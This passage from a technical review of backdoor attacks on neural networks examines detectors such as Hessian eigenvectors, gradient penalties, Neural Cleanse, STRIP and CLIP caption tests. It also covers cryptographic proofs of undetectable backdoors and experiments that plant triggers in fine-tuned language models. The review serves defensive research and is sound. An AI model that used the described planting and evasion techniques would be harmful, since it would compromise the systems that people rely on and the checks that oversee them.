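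The proof leaves out the second part of the Hessian, which doesn't always vanish. At the top of the hill in this example, the output is 0.9 and ∇²f equals −0.9 in every direction. If the triggered input's true label is −1, the second part is (0.9 + 1) × −0.9, or about −1.7. This is large but the same in every direction, so it doesn't help identify the trigger. In a real network, it might differ between directions and reveal something about the trigger.

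A model's output can be flat around a triggered input and still change sharply elsewhere. If adding a trigger of length s raises the score by E, the slope must be at least E/s somewhere on the line between the clean and triggered inputs. A defender who knew where to measure could find this slope, but the output may be flat around both the clean inputs and the triggered ones.

Granziol argues that two different photographs with the same patch are close in the network's features, though not in their pixel values, because long training draws all images with the same label towards a common point. In a CIFAR-10 network with 1% of the data poisoned, the average features of the nine other classes were between 5.1 and 6.2 units from the average of the target class. Adding the trigger reduced these distances to between 1.1 and 1.8.

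This supports the idea that triggered images gather near the target class. But the theory applies only when distances are small compared with ℓ, and Granziol gives no estimate of ℓ for the network. The output's slope with respect to the pixels also depends on how fast the features change with the pixels, so two images can have similar features without the output being flat between them.

### When the trigger becomes visible in real networks

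Granziol trained 110-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with a small L-shaped trigger, and computed the top eigenvectors of the input Hessian, averaged over many images. As the poisoning fraction rose, the attack began to work before the top eigenvector began to resemble the trigger, so there was a range of poisoning fractions in which looking at the eigenvector would miss a working backdoor. This range appeared both when the poisoned images were fixed in advance, as in ordinary data poisoning, and when an attacker inside the training process chose them again on every pass.

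The trigger did not always appear in the first eigenvector, so a defender should inspect several. For fixed poison on CIFAR-10, the trigger's largest overlap with any eigenvector was 0.50 at a poisoning fraction of 1%, 0.38 at 2% (with the second eigenvector) and 0.50 at 3%. Computing the overlap requires knowing the trigger. A defender doesn't know it, so in practice someone would have to look for a suspicious shape in a picture of each eigenvector.

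For WaNet's subtle warps, the Hessian's top eigenvector showed a grid pattern with only 0.1% of the data poisoned. A trigger that people can hardly see in a picture may be easier to see in the Hessian.

### Penalising steep directions

If a backdoor needs a steep direction, training can discourage steepness. Granziol adds a penalty to the loss:

loss + κ ‖gradient of the loss with respect to the input‖²

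where κ sets the strength. A short trigger is expensive under this penalty because it has to change the output over a small distance. So is any fine detail that the model needs for its ordinary task, which is why accuracy falls. The table shows results with 2% of the data poisoned and with random cropping and flipping of the training images:

| Penalty κ | 10,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
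| Clean accuracy, 90 passes | 80.9% | 79.2% | 75.2% |
| Attack success, 90 passes | 82.1% | 72.0% | 6.6% |
| Clean accuracy, 450 passes | 84.2% | 82.3% | 79.1% |
| Attack success, 450 passes | 88.2% | 82.0% | 70.7% |

After 90 passes, the strongest penalty almost eliminated the backdoor, but accuracy was nearly six percentage points lower than with the weakest. Training five times as long recovered about four of those points but raised the attack success rate to 71%. This nearly matches the result with the middle penalty after 90 passes, so here the longer training mostly cancelled the effect of the stronger penalty. Granziol describes networks trained with the penalty and image augmentation as immune to data poisoning, but these figures don't support so strong a claim.

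For kernel regression, Granziol proves that a stronger penalty always makes the model fit its training data less closely. Granziol also says that no defence can eliminate poisoning without reducing expressive power, but the proof covers only this penalty. In a linear model, the penalty amounts to stronger ridge regularisation, which Granziol and Flynn found can help the attacker.

The theory is less clear about whether the penalty makes a surviving backdoor easier to see. Granziol shows that, with an exponential kernel, the penalty acts like a larger ℓ, and concludes that the near-clone regime becomes harder to reach. The formula R = δ²/ℓ⁴ implies the opposite, since a larger ℓ makes the same distance smaller relative to ℓ and the curvature fainter. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, however, the trigger showed up more clearly with the penalty. At 2% poison, its largest overlap with an eigenvector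 was 0.95 with κ = 10,000 and 0.38 without a penalty.

### Reconstructing the trigger

An older approach searches for an input change that makes the model give one particular label. In 2019, Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, treated each label in turn as the possible target t. For each one, they looked for a mask m and a pattern p that minimise

classification loss for label t on (1 − m) x + m p, plus λ × (total size of m)

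averaged over a set of clean images x. The first term makes the pattern work, and the second keeps it small. They adjusted λ so that the result changed over 99% of the images to label t.

Adding a pattern that turns every image into a given class should take a fairly large change in a clean model, but if the model has a backdoor to that class, a change no larger than the attacker's trigger is enough. The method scores each label by taking the distance between its pattern's size and the median size, then dividing by 1.4826 times the median of all such distances. It flags labels with small patterns that score above 2. For example, if the median pattern covers 80 pixels and the median distance is 10, a label with a 16-pixel pattern scores 64/14.8, or about 4.3.

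All six backdoored models in the experiments scored above 3, and their clean counterparts scored below 2. However, in a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels, the method also flagged 23 labels that had no backdoor. A threshold of 2 makes such errors likely when there are many labels, because about 29 of the 1,283 would fall beyond it even if the sizes were normally distributed.

The reconstructed pattern may differ from the attacker's trigger. For a model that recognizes handwritten digits, it appeared in the same corner as the original but had a size of 12 instead of 16. For another model, whose attacker had designed the trigger to excite particular neurons, it appeared elsewhere in the image and was less than a tenth of the original's size. The same effect produces the unintended alternative triggers described earlier. These differences don't harm detection, because the method only has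 to find some small pattern that works.

The method assumes that the trigger is small, works on any image and affects only a minority of labels. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, point out that large triggers, such as a faint cartoon covering the whole picture, evade the method. It can also miss blended and warped triggers because they change many pixels slightly.

Later methods search the model's features instead of the picture's pixels, but they can miss a backdoor if they search only the picture's features. *CLIP-Inspector* considers a customer who pays an outside firm to adapt CLIP by tuning its text prompts, without changing its image or text encoder. A backdoor planted this way changes the features of the class descriptions that the model compares with the picture. It barely changes the features of a triggered picture, so searching those for an abnormal direction finds little.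 Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead examine the text encoder of a fine-tuned model with AMDET, a method that needs no prior knowledge of the training data, the trigger or the target.

### Testing inputs as they arrive

A defender who cannot inspect the model can still test each input. STRIP blends the incoming picture with, say, 100 clean ones and checks how the model labels each blend. When a clean picture of an 8 is blended with other digits, the predictions vary. If the picture carries a trigger that works on any image, the model gives most of the blends the target label.

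Gao and colleagues measure the variation by entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p runs over the probabilities that the model assigns to the labels. A prediction made with complete certainty has an entropy of 0 bits, and an even split between two labels has 1 bit. The defender averages the entropy over the blends and rejects inputs with an unusually low value, choosing the threshold from clean pictures alone. At a threshold that rejects 1% of clean inputs, STRIP caught all the triggered images in tests on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, and missed 1.85% of the handwritten digits marked with a small square. That rejection rate is a drawback for a busy system, which would turn away 10,000 of every million legitimate images.

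The test assumes that the trigger works on any image and survives the blending. Gao and colleagues broke the first assumption with a trigger trained to work on only seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. It succeeded 98.2% of the time on those seven, but only 12.4% and 19.7% of the time on two others. They concede that STRIP appears ineffective against such triggers unless the defender already has triggered examples for comparison. *MISA* (2021) shows that the second assumption can fail for ordinary triggers. In some models, the network no longer recognised the trigger after blending, and the entropies of clean and triggered images overlapped so much that no threshold could separate them. Pictures with a trigger in the main part of the image could even have higher entropy than clean ones.

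### Detecting triggered images by neighbouring descriptions

STRIP works poorly on CLIP, which classifies a picture by finding the closest caption, such as "a photo of a goldfish". Newer tests use the captions as well, because a poisoned CLIP that has learned to connect the trigger with the goldfish caption will match it to a triggered picture of a dog, even though the picture doesn't look like a goldfish.

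*Test-Time Multimodal Backdoor Detection by Contrastive Prompting* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to write two kinds of text for each class. One describes the class in detail, and the other adds an irrelevant sentence to the class name. How well a clean picture matches the text differs quite a lot between the two kinds, but the difference is smaller for a picture with the trigger. The test adds up the differences over all classes and flags pictures with a low total. It needs only the numbers that CLIP returns for pictures and texts, not its weights.

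In *Test-Time Poisoned Sample Detection by Exploiting Shallow Malicious Matching in Backdoored CLIP*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (ICLR 2026) compare a picture with the caption the model chose and with rewordings of that caption. A clean picture of a goldfish lies close to the caption and its rewordings, a pattern they call deep matching. A triggered picture lies close to the caption, sometimes closer than a clean one, but far from the rewordings. They call this shallow matching.

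Their method, Subspace Detection, works as follows:

1. It takes the predicted caption and makes variants by paraphrasing, translating and changing the font of the characters.
2. It finds the few main directions in which the variants' features differ, using principal component analysis.
3. It samples points in this subspace beyond the variants, further away from the original caption.
4. It flags the picture if its average distance from these points exceeds a threshold set on clean pictures.

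Song and colleagues tested it on a CLIP model that they had poisoned using 500,000 captioned pictures. The table shows the AUROC averaged over seven attacks, including BadNets, blending and WaNet. AUROC is the probability that the test scores a random triggered picture as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Test pictures | STRIP | Paraphrased caption only | Subspace Detection |
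|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 0.456 | 0.686 | 0.922 |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons and so on) | 0.480 | 0.651 | 0.858 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.466 | 0.649 | 0.873 |

The third step is essential. Sampling points towards the original caption instead of away from it lowered the result for BadNets from 0.962 to 0.525, and for WaNet from 0.931 to 0.246.

An AUROC of 0.92 is a large improvement, but the method still rates the clean picture as more suspicious than the triggered one in 8% of pairs. The AUROC also doesn't show how many triggered pictures the method would catch at the low false-alarm rate a busy service needs. An attacker might also avoid shallow matching by pairing the trigger with many different descriptions of the target in the poisoned data. The trigger would then match the whole neighbourhood, weakening the signal.

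### What the undetectability proofs cover

Each of these tests fails against some attacks. Cryptographers have proved that in certain settings no test can catch every attack, assuming that some standard computational problems are hard. But the attacker in these proofs does more than poison data.

Goldwasser and colleagues describe a signature-based backdoor that nobody can detect by querying the model alone. The attacker plants it by modifying the model directly. In their second backdoor, which is closer to data poisoning, the attacker must use the prescribed training algorithm and data, and controls only the random numbers that the algorithm draws. No efficient test can find this backdoor, even with access to the weights and training data. The proof covers models built on a single layer of random features, where those random numbers become part of the weights.

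In May 2026, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, extended this type of guarantee to ordinary pre-trained image classifiers. The attacker takes a finished model and edits the layers that turn its features into a label. The edit adds a faint signal along a secret direction with few non-zero entries, and then covers it with random noise on the affected weights. To find the backdoor, a defender has to tell apart two kinds of random vectors:

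pure noise, with covariance I, and noise with covariance I + θ v vᵀ

where v is the secret sparse direction and θ is the strength of the signal. This is the Sparse PCA problem. If v has about 32 non-zero entries out of 1,024, for example, there are far too many possible positions to try them all. For weak enough signals, computer scientists believe that no efficient algorithm does much better than guessing.

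On CIFAR-10, the backdoor succeeded between 93.5% and 99.6% of the time, depending on the architecture. Three detectors, including Neural Cleanse, had an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is no better than guessing.

The guarantee compares the backdoored model with the original model plus the same kind of noise. It doesn't cover a defender who has the original weights and can subtract them. Choudhary and colleagues also argue that the noisy version behaves exactly like the original classifier if the original makes its decisions by a sufficient margin. Yet the backdoored models lost between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points of clean accuracy. Either the noise caused this loss, in which case the noisy version wasn't equivalent to the original, or the noisy version kept its full accuracy, in which case a defender with a test set could often tell it from the backdoored model. The theorem describes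 the limit of very large layers, and the match is evidently imperfect at realistic sizes.

### Poisoning alone

Nobody has proved anything comparable for an attacker who can only poison data. The near-clone result shows that one test fails in an idealised model. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that a backdoor can look just like a natural feature, but their argument is about missing information, not computing power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) reviews the known cryptographic backdoors and finds that all of them enter the model by some route other than the labels of poisoned data.

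Kaneko also proves that poisoned labels can plant a backdoor only if some efficient algorithm can learn, from examples, the rule V that decides whether an input counts as triggered. Suppose the attacker plants the backdoor by training on examples labelled according to V. If the attack works, the trained model gives the malicious output when V holds and not otherwise, so training has learned V. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and learn V with the same error rate.

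Kaneko fine-tuned four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on lists of 16 numbers. In one experiment, a list was a trigger if the number in a secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attackers' models told new triggers from non-triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models with 85% to 93%. In the other experiment, the rule combined all 16 numbers with secret weights, in a way that cryptographers consider hard to learn. Both sides' models were about 50% accurate on new lists, although the attackers' models had memorised most of their training examples.

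The theorem is about reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. It assumes that the defender already has representative triggered inputs, and it doesn't cover poisoned samples that the attacker has optimised using a secret key. It also solves the easier part of the defender's problem, since anyone who recognises the malicious output can check whether an input is a trigger by running the poisoned model on it, however the attacker planted the backdoor. Finding a trigger without having seen one is harder. For example, a model can easily learn from examples to respond to a random 20-character password, but the theorem doesn't help a defender guess the password.

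Kaneko tested how far an existing search method, PICCOLO, could fill this gap. Each trigger was a set of one to ten strings that all had to appear in the input. PICCOLO proposed likely strings from the poisoned model, and the model's responses served as the labels. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with the true labels. With three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many. With ten, most runs failed to recover the rule even with 10,000 examples.
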